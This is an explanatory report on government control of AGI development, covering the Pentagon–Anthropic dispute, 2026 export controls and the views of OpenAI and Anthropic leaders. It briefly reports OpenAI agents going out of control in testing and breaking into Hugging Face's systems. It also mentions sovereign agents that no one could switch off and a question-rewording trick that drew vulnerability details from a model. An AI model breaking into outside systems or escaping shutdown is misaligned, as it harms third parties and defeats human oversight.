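# What leaders of AI companies expect: will governments take over the development of AGI?

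## What would count as a government takeover, and what has happened so far?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though people who use the term disagree about exactly what qualifies. No government runs any of the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

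Since 2023, executives and researchers at AI companies have talked in public about whether governments will take control of AGI development. Some expect it, some want it, and some raise the possibility mainly to argue for a policy that would prevent it. Most of this talk concerns the United States, where most of the companies are. The statements are hard to compare because "control" can mean anything from seeing a company's test report to owning the company, and because statements that sound like predictions are often wishes or threats.

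### Five degrees of control

1. Disclosure and voluntary testing. The developer tells officials about its models and lets outsiders test them, and the company still decides what to do with the results. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The terms are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023).
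2. Power to block a release. The company trains what it likes, and officials decide whether anyone outside may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration holds this power over new medicines.
3. Compelled service. The government orders a company to work for it, on the government's terms. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law of 1950, allows some of this in the name of national defence. Officials used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to steer medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).
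4. Part ownership. The state holds shares in the company. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board.
5. A state-run project or full ownership. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the comparison people reach for most often. Several states could also run a project together, as European governments do at the physics laboratory CERN.

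A government takeover of AGI development is any arrangement in which a government, not the company, makes the final decisions about developing the most capable models. Disclosure requirements don't count, and neither does a veto on release, because the company still chooses what to train. A state-run project does count. Compelled service counts only if the order covers training. The Pentagon would take over a good deal of development if it dictated how the next model behaves, but none if it only demanded priority access to a finished model. Government shareholding counts if it carries control of the company, which is nationalization. A government can also direct a privately owned company through orders, contracts, licences or threats, which many writers call soft nationalization.

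The order of the list is rough. A veto that officials use every month would constrain a developer far more than a passive 10% shareholding, and a company that expects the veto has less reason to train the model at all. The distinctions still matter, because two chief executives who say that "the government will step in" may seem to agree when one means mandatory safety tests and the other means a guarded federal laboratory. Speakers also differ about whether the government would step in when AGI arrives, after a disaster, or once a rival state gets close.

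### Forecasts, preferences and conditional warnings

The second ambiguity concerns what kind of claim a speaker is making. Here are three invented sentences about the same event.

- A forecast: "By 2030 the US government will be running the leading AGI project."
- A preference: "The US government should be running the leading AGI project."
- A conditional warning: "If the companies can't stop China stealing their models, the US government will end up running the leading AGI project."

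Only the forecast can turn out plainly right or wrong, and only if it gives a date and describes a clear enough event. The preference implies nothing about probability, since someone can want a national project and think it very unlikely. The conditional warning is a claim only about what happens if the condition holds, and people usually issue such warnings in the hope of changing the condition. If security improves and no takeover follows, that doesn't make the warning wrong. The warning is also the easiest of the three to misquote, because dropping the if-clause turns it into a forecast.

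An executive who says a takeover is coming may be predicting it, inviting it, or telling legislators to act before someone worse does, and the context doesn't always make clear which. Governments' actions are somewhat clearer, and before 2026 they mostly consisted of requiring disclosure. The Biden administration used an information-gathering part of the DPA to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans called even that overreach.

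### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon originally agreed to these limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts adopt language permitting "any lawful use", which conflicted with Anthropic's terms.

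On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg about two threats (*US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). The government could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars or discourages the use of a supplier's products in defence work, or it could invoke the DPA and use the software whether or not Anthropic agreed.

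Whether the DPA could do that depends, in Rozenshtein's analysis, on what the government would have demanded. He later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, though his analysis concedes a fair amount to the Pentagon. The government ordinarily uses the act to have its orders filled first. The act's broader powers let the president make a company accept contracts and let him allocate goods and services on conditions he considers necessary, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the statute tilted that argument towards the government. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain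 Claude to remove the model's own safeguards, the order would look much more like a demand for a new product, and it would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled.

That legal distinction is close to the one between compelled service and a takeover. Anthropic would stay in charge of development if it had to supply the same model on new terms, but not if it were forced to retrain the model. The reports of the meeting describe a demand about permitted uses, so the threat of 24 February counts as compelled service, the third degree, and not as a takeover. Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change what Anthropic did. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

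Anthropic let the deadline pass, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company rather than compel it. On 27 February he announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The law firm Venable quotes both orders in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Formal notice followed on 4 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

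None of the five degrees describes this very well. A customer who stops buying from a company doesn't take control of it, but Hegseth also ordered other companies not to trade with Anthropic, on military work or anything else, to punish Anthropic for refusing a demand. This is best described as an attempt at soft nationalization that had not worked, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions, although it lost the business. Before either threat was carried out, Rozenshtein noticed that the two were at odds, because the supply-chain label implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while the DPA threat implied that the military could not do without it.

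Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company challenged the designations in two courts. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government measures challenged in her court. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation. It decided that the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

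Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She struck down the designation before her, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after branding it a possible saboteur. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes her as saying that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

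Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Government lawyers told the Washington court that the two designations were distinct acts under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September that court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that it was reasonable to designate a supplier that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down during a military operation, according to Defense News's *US appeals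 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

So only one of the two designations still stands. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), the legal commentator Samuel Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and the court could decide either way.

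The September ruling has a narrow subject, but it matters to the question of a takeover because it accepts that a developer's own limits on use can count as a security risk. It gives the Pentagon no power to make a developer do anything. If it stands, though, a defence secretary can threaten the next company with much better odds of winning in court.

### June: a voluntary framework and a compulsory order

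While that case was running, Trump issued an executive order on 2 June that set up a way for developers and the government to cooperate voluntarily over the release of new models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order falls under the first degree of control, which covers disclosure and voluntary testing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at short notice. Late on 12 June it switched both models off for everyone.

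According to media accounts that Eva Roytburg summarised in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026), the order came after Amazon researchers found that rewording a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and took this to the White House. Amazon is both a large investor in Anthropic and a seller of rival models. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competing models could produce the same material without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether the danger justified the order, partly because the government did not publish its letter at the time, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told a House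 committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to, S&P Global reported in July 2026.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from leaving the country. Mayer Brown found that this use of them was new in two ways. First, the letter may have treated the model itself as the controlled item, which Commerce had never done before. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Second, the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with staff in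 Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

The government backed down in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, he lifted the controls altogether, and the company restored access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

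This was the second degree of control, a block on release, and the government imposed it, whereas it had only threatened to use the DPA. It was also a recall, since customers already had the models. The licence requirement even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States, and for Mythos 5 that lasted two weeks. Restricting which of a company's researchers may use its best model begins to extend government control to development. If the order had stayed in force, there would have been a reasonable case for calling it a takeover. But it ended in under three weeks, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials used it to steer what Anthropic trained next.

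The episode made voluntary requests harder to refuse, though. On the day that Lutnick eased the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would release its next models, the GPT-5.6 generation, to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. It described this as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just watched a competitor lose its flagship products overnight. In practice, the arrangement looked much like a licensing system, although two companies in one month are too few to support a general conclusion.

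### Pledges in the autumn and bills in December

After June the administration returned to seeking voluntary commitments. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact that calls for internal safety controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress, but has no enforcement mechanism. Joe Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". Asked about outside inspection, Trump said it was very hard to have somebody get into such complex models. These remarks suggest he was not preparing to run an AGI project, though seven months earlier he had banned one developer from the whole federal government.

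The pact had no deadlines until December, when the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Alina Maria Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These commitments again amount to disclosure and voluntary testing. Anthropic is now making safety promises to a task force whose vice chairs include Emil Michael, the official who insisted after the August ruling that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

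Congress has proposed much more than the executive branch has asked for, but so far has passed none of it. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Akul Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were in circulation in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones.

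The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its history suggests that opinion has moved fast. The July version had Republican and Democratic sponsors and promised uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, leaves stronger state laws in place, and its former Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would turn the administration's current practice into law. Both bills belong at the second degree, but unlike in June, a statute would set out the grounds and the procedure in advance.

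The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let the regulator impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The regulator would have the final say over how fast a developer may advance, as well as over what it releases. If a takeover is judged by who makes the final decisions about development, the draft comes closer to one than anything the executive branch did in 2026, even though it would not change who owns the companies.

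It is uncertain whether the SAFE AI Act will become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Even if it passed early in 2027, it would not take full effect until the second half of 2028. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

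## What have OpenAI's executives said?

By the spring of 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling interviewers that AGI should be a government project. He also said that the US government was not going to build it, and that OpenAI therefore should.

### 2023: a government project, licences and an international agency

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the journalist Kara Swisher asked Altman why a company that began as a nonprofit had taken on investors. He answered that OpenAI had needed more capital than anyone would give to a nonprofit. He added that in "a really well-functioning society" the work "would've been a government project" (transcript in Swisher, *Sam Altman on What Makes Him 'Super Nervous' About AI*, 2023). Swisher took him to mean that the government would have paid for it, but Altman said the government would also have started the project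 itself, as the country had done with other things before.

Altman also said that OpenAI had sought public funding without success. When Swisher described the government as a possible funder, he replied "We talked to them", and when she returned to the subject later he said "We tried". He named no agency, year or sum. He also didn't say whether OpenAI would have accepted government direction in return, which matters more here because a company can stay in charge of its research if it takes a grant, but not if it is absorbed into a federal project.

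Altman put the preference more strongly that spring, when Bari Weiss of The Free Press asked about his comparison of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project. He said AGI "should be a government project, not a private company project", and insisted that he really believed it. But he didn't think the government would do a competent job any time soon, and he thought it far better for OpenAI to go ahead than to wait for China's government to build AGI.

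Altman is clear that he would prefer a public project and that he doesn't expect one, at least in the near term. This position is convenient for OpenAI, because the company doesn't have to act on his support for a public project as long as he judges the government incompetent. His view may still be sincere, but he did not say how a government could show that it was competent, or what OpenAI would do if one did.

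Weiss also raised, without much hope, the idea of democratically electing the heads of AI companies. Altman thought it was probably a good idea. He wondered aloud about letting OpenAI's users elect its chief executive, but conceded that this would leave out everyone else the technology affects. When Weiss doubted that people in government understood AI well enough to regulate it, he told her to trust the government more than him, since voters can at least remove it. He made much the same argument three years later.

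That spring, Altman asked Washington for disclosure, which is the lowest of the five degrees of control and more modest than a federal project. He told Swisher he wanted "government auditors sitting in our buildings", with access to OpenAI's unreleased models and to its internal plans whenever it began a large training run. He told Weiss that officials could immediately start auditing training runs above some threshold of computing power, because this step was "impossible to screw up".

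On 16 May 2023 Altman went further, proposing to a Senate subcommittee that developers should need a licence to release their models. They would also have to pass tests before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) adds that the licensing body could be American or global and would deal with the most powerful systems. Altman wanted the United States to act first, though he thought that "to be effective we do need something global". The licensing body would have the power to block releases, which is the second degree of control.

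Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's short statement *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It discusses superintelligence, which they defined as AI systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They found it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that technology this powerful would need special treatment, and they suggested two political arrangements for it.

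The first was coordination among the leading developers, and the founders gave two examples. Major governments could set up "a project that many current efforts become part of". Or the developers could agree to limit how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI grow each year, with a new international organisation to back up the agreement. A joint project would be a takeover at the fifth degree if the governments made the final decisions. The limit on growth would leave the companies separate, but it is close to the power that the SAFE AI Act draft would give a US regulator in 2026. The founders presented both examples as possibilities, without choosing between them or saying how likely either was.

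The second arrangement was an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Inspectors could find the projects partly by tracking computing power and energy use. The founders imagined companies first adopting some of the rules voluntarily and individual countries then imposing them. The founders wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold.

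The last part of the statement explains why the founders didn't ask governments to forbid superintelligence. They thought stopping it would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the cost of building it falls every year while the number of builders grows. In their view, governments could merge the projects, inspect them or slow them down, but probably couldn't prevent them. The founders listed an international AGI project only as an option, though people sometimes cite the statement as evidence that OpenAI expected one. The closest they came to a prediction was about what AI would be able to do.

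In New Delhi on 7 June 2023, Altman said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea." He was discussing how countries such as India could use AI to improve public services like health care (Phartiyal, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*). Funding research for that purpose would give India no say over how OpenAI develops AGI, so the remark has no bearing on a government takeover.

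OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In March 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman said that no one person should control it, and admitted that the board's legal ability to fire him hadn't quite worked in practice, which he called a governance failure. He also said that no company should be making decisions about AGI and that governments needed to set "rules of the road", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He expected the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others to accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect OpenAI from competitors. He said this wasn't true and that he was "willing to be misunderstood".

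Fridman had asked about personal power, not a government project, so Altman's answer doesn't show that he had dropped the idea of a Manhattan Project in favor of ordinary regulation. Two years later, he still liked the idea.

### The questions on X, 28 February 2026

On February 27, 2026, hours after the Trump administration moved to exclude Anthropic from government work, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The next day, Altman invited questions about the agreement on X. One person asked whether the government might try to nationalize OpenAI or other AI development. Altman replied that he obviously didn't know but had thought about it, then made three different kinds of statement.

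- A preference: it might be better if building AGI were a government project.
- A forecast: it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".
- A policy request: "close partnership" between governments and AI companies is "super important".

Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* quotes Altman's forecast and request but replaces his preference with an ellipsis. A reader who knows his answer only from that article would think he considers nationalization unlikely and has no particular wish for it.

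The preference is milder than it was in 2023, when he said that AGI *should* be a government project and that he really believed it. But an offhand reply on social media is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, and he wrote it in a week when it would have been odd for the head of an AI company to volunteer praise for nationalization. That he mentioned it at all suggests his view is settled.

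An outsider can learn little from Altman's forecast. He gave no date or probability, and an event that isn't "super likely" could have a 3% chance or a 40% chance. He also tied the forecast to the current trajectory without saying what would change it. If the government took over OpenAI in 2029 after a catastrophic cyberattack, he could fairly say that the trajectory had changed. He didn't say what form of takeover he had in mind either, and someone could reasonably assign very different probabilities to a government purchase of shares and a federal laboratory.

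"Close partnership" is even vaguer. It could mean safety testing by government scientists, defence contracts, or public help with building power stations. None of these requires OpenAI to give up the final say over its models. Altman also didn't say whether he saw partnership as a substitute for a government project or a step towards one.

Other answers in the session are more relevant to control, because they concern a contract OpenAI had just signed with the Pentagon. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces many of them. Altman said that OpenAI had originally planned to do only unclassified work, that the deal "was definitely rushed", and that he had hurried in order to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry. He had asked the Pentagon to offer similar terms to every other developer. He thought Anthropic had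 focused on specific prohibitions in its contract, while OpenAI was comfortable citing existing law, and that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did".

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, also answered questions. She had managed the response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance while working in the Obama White House. She said OpenAI would keep control over how it trains its models and which requests they refuse. If that is right, the Pentagon became a customer with broad rights to use the models, and the agreement falls well short of a takeover.

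Mulligan relied more on engineering than on contractual promises. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but had insisted on writing the relevant surveillance and weapons laws into the contract, so that a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the limits. The military could reach the models only through OpenAI's cloud service. She argued that this kept the models out of autonomous weapons because such weapons need to run their AI on board. OpenAI's engineers would work alongside the military users, and the company could tighten the safeguards whenever it chose. She put the contract's value at a few million dollars, against company revenue of more than $20 billion, and said OpenAI was doing the work for the country, not the money. These are the company's own descriptions of its contract, and Mulligan had strong reason to present it favorably.

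Altman was less confident about what the government might do next. He said that Pentagon officials had made no threats, open or implied, to get the agreement. But when someone asked whether OpenAI might be labelled a supply-chain risk after a future disagreement about what was legal, he said he was worried about that. He wrote that OpenAI would take on the fight if it had to, but that the deal "clearly exposes us to some risk". He called the designation of Anthropic a very bad decision and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it.

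Altman's worry is arguably more useful for understanding government control than his answer on nationalization, because he described a specific measure, which the government had announced against a competitor the day before, and a plausible trigger for using it again. He didn't call this soft nationalization, and he again gave no probability, but he evidently took the danger seriously, while he thought full nationalization unlikely.

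### Should elected governments have more power than companies?

Several of Altman's answers that day rested on the principle that the unelected heads of private companies should not have as much power as an elected government. He wrote that he was "terrified of a world where AI companies act like they have more power", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also tried to see the dispute from the Pentagon's side. He said the industry tells the military that AI will decide geopolitical conflicts and that China is rushing ahead, then refuses to help and implies that the military is evil. He doubted that he would react well to that in the military's place.

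His deference had limits. He said that OpenAI would switch its models off if the Pentagon broke the agreed rules, but not merely because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. "We trust their authority," he wrote. He also said that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance of Americans even if Congress made it legal, because such surveillance would violate the Constitution. He was uneasy about spying abroad but didn't think the decision was his to make. So OpenAI would defer to the government within the law, while reserving some right to judge for itself what the Constitution allows. Altman's language makes the contrast with Anthropic sound sharper than it is, since both companies say they would refuse to do some things for the military.

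He made the same point to his staff a few days later. He told them that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026).

Many people were unpersuaded. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reports that earlier that week Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's refusal to sign a contract without explicit bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that some of his critics started a campaign to get ChatGPT users to switch to Claude. Semafor doubted the premise. It found it easy enough to imagine a world in which AI companies have more power than governments, whatever Altman might wish, because the companies are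 heading for trillion-dollar valuations and their products shape how people get information.

The more basic objection came from Slashdot readers, who ridiculed Altman's statement that the US government does its best to follow the law. The objection is a good one, although anonymous comments prove nothing about the government. The case for deferring to elected officials is much weaker if they ignore the law, and the judges in Anthropic's two cases disagreed about whether the government had done so. Altman's principle gives a company little guidance while such a question is unsettled.

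Some OpenAI employees also publicly opposed the Pentagon, through the court brief supporting Anthropic. They didn't necessarily disagree with Altman, who had condemned the designation himself. An employee could believe that elected governments should have more authority than companies and still object to a government punishing a company for declining a contract.

In an interview that the journalist Laurie Segall released on 2 April, Altman still called it "very important that the governments are more powerful" than AI companies, but he admitted that he had been "miscalibrated" about how much people currently mistrust the government. The remarks appear in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down* (2026).

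That month OpenAI also made the idea of partnership more specific. It published a set of policy proposals for the arrival of superintelligence, which Altman compared in scale to the New Deal, the US government programmes of the 1930s. According to The New Republic, OpenAI called for new public-private partnerships to finance and speed up the energy infrastructure that AI needs, which the magazine read as an admission that the company needs federal help. Other critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). By July OpenAI was also in very early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Neither the energy partnerships nor the stake would put officials in charge of training models. This suggests that OpenAI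 wants a partnership in which it receives substantial public support but keeps making its own decisions.

### September 2026: the review of Astra

Altman's next substantial remarks about government came in September, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had placed in its "critical" category for cyber capabilities. That category calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because a group of its AI agents had gone out of control during testing and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

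The Trump administration reviewed Astra before release under its voluntary framework, which can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman called the review "a productive process". He confirmed that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He expected working closely with the official AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models grow more capable.

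Altman had been asking for government access to unreleased models since 2023, so that "of course" may mean he was glad to agree. But after the events of June, a company might agree to a voluntary review whatever it thought of the idea. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, or if the reviewers had found something they disliked.

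Altman told Axios he suspected that companies like his would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The 2023 statement had raised the idea of a limit on the growth of capabilities, backed by an international organisation. In Altman's account to Axios, developers slow down because their own controls have to catch up, and no government sets the limit.

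He made the remarks in North Carolina, at a meeting of technology ministers from the G20 group of large economies. Howard Lutnick, who had signed the June order against Anthropic, interviewed him on stage. Altman told the audience that "people should run the future, not AI". About two weeks earlier, he had voiced concern about a few powerful companies dominating AI, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. He did not return to the idea of a government project on either occasion, and "people" could mean voters, officials, users or OpenAI's staff.

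Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo that week about "sovereign agents". These would be AI systems whose weights are spread over so many places that no human could switch them off, so they would have no real owner. Ball was not writing about nationalization, but if he is right, a government that took control of every frontier developer would still not control all the advanced AI in the world.

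Altman also told Axios that after his Senate testimony in 2023 he had believed lawmakers would establish a basic framework for advanced AI, which they didn't do. "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," he said. He blamed the pace of the technology and the general difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big. This is one of the few predictions about government by an OpenAI executive that is definite enough to check, although he described it only in hindsight. He had expected more government action than there was. OpenAI got a voluntary review and a voluntary pact from Washington that month.

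## What have Anthropic's executives said?

Dario Amodei has made most of Anthropic's public comments about state control of AGI. His co-founder Jack Clark has also discussed AI and government, but in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, he talked about government as a user of AI rather than its owner. Clark thought government might adopt the technology slightly faster than his host, the economist Tyler Cowen, expected, and that large, established companies might resist more.

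Amodei's basic attitude has changed little since 2023. He is uncomfortable with private companies holding so much power, but he doesn't want to hand it to whoever is in office either. However, he now asks for much more binding regulation than he used to.

### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei who would control the most capable models in five years if things went well. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Amodei expected "substantial involvement of some kind of government or assembly of government bodies". He thought it would be naive to simply give the models to the United Nations or the politicians of the day. He wanted a politically legitimate process that included the builders, elected authorities and the people the technology affects. When Patel pressed him on what the body would look like, he said nobody could know in advance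 and people should experiment while the technology was still weak.

This is a forecast, and Patel's question gives it a rough date of 2028. But a government could be substantially involved by testing models before release or by owning the company, so nobody could have used the forecast to tell whether a takeover was likely. It had arguably come true by June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models.

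Patel also asked whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that gains the power over time to appoint most of the company's board, would control AGI if Anthropic built it. Amodei answered that the trust makes decisions for Anthropic, but that this didn't mean Anthropic should decide about AGI for humanity. He said "some broad committee somewhere" might manage the AGIs of all the companies. He came closest to endorsing a takeover in the interview when he added that unsolved safety problems could justify "a certain amount of centralized control from the government" until someone solved them.

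Amodei's remark about a bunker is easy to misquote. Patel asked when Anthropic would move to somewhere like Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's desert laboratory. Amodei recalled a running joke that people would build AGI in a data centre next to a nuclear power plant next to a bunker. He said something like that might happen, though perhaps less cartoonishly. He later explained that the bunker was a metaphor and that he was worried about thieves getting into data centres. He didn't say who would run the site.

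Amodei was more specific on The Ezra Klein Show, in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (April 2024). Ezra Klein of The New York Times first asked him whether governments needed to build their own models to regulate the technology competently. Amodei thought this would happen "in some places" but would be difficult in practice, because a government might have to find $100 billion for one model and recruit the staff under government hiring rules. He was more confident that officials should be using and adapting the models that companies had already built. His forecast doesn't imply a takeover, because Anthropic could stay fully in charge of its own work while governments built separate models.

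Amodei then brought up private power himself. He said running one of these companies made him "kind of uncomfortable", and that it felt a little wrong for the technology to end up in private hands, although he thought it was fine for the time being. "There's something undemocratic about that much power concentration," he said.

Klein had heard much the same from the heads of most AI companies, and it reminded him of the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet". Amazon had just put $2.75 billion into Anthropic and would not want the government to nationalize its investment. Klein also knew of no case where private industry had built something so powerful and then handed it to the public.

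Amodei agreed that Klein was right to be sceptical. He said it might make sense to think about the government's role in "stewarding this technology" once models reached AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), on the scale Anthropic uses to rank its models by how dangerous they are. Its models were then at ASL-2, and the company hadn't finished defining ASL-4. Amodei expected it to cover models that could give a state such as North Korea, China or Russia a substantial military advantage, or that were close to being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. He guessed that models would reach ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028.

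According to the transcript of the interview, he also suspected there was some way a company could then hand over "the most dangerous or societally sensitive components" of its models "without fully turning off the commercial tap". In this partial takeover, the state would get the dangerous capabilities and the company would keep its customers. Amodei didn't explain how this would work, and it is hard to see how it could, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding holes in insecure code. He cited the world wars as a precedent, because industry had adapted to the state's needs then. Klein pointed out that this had taken an actual world war. Amodei hoped that a convincing demonstration of the danger would be enough, so that people could "learn bloodlessly".

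### 2025: help from the government

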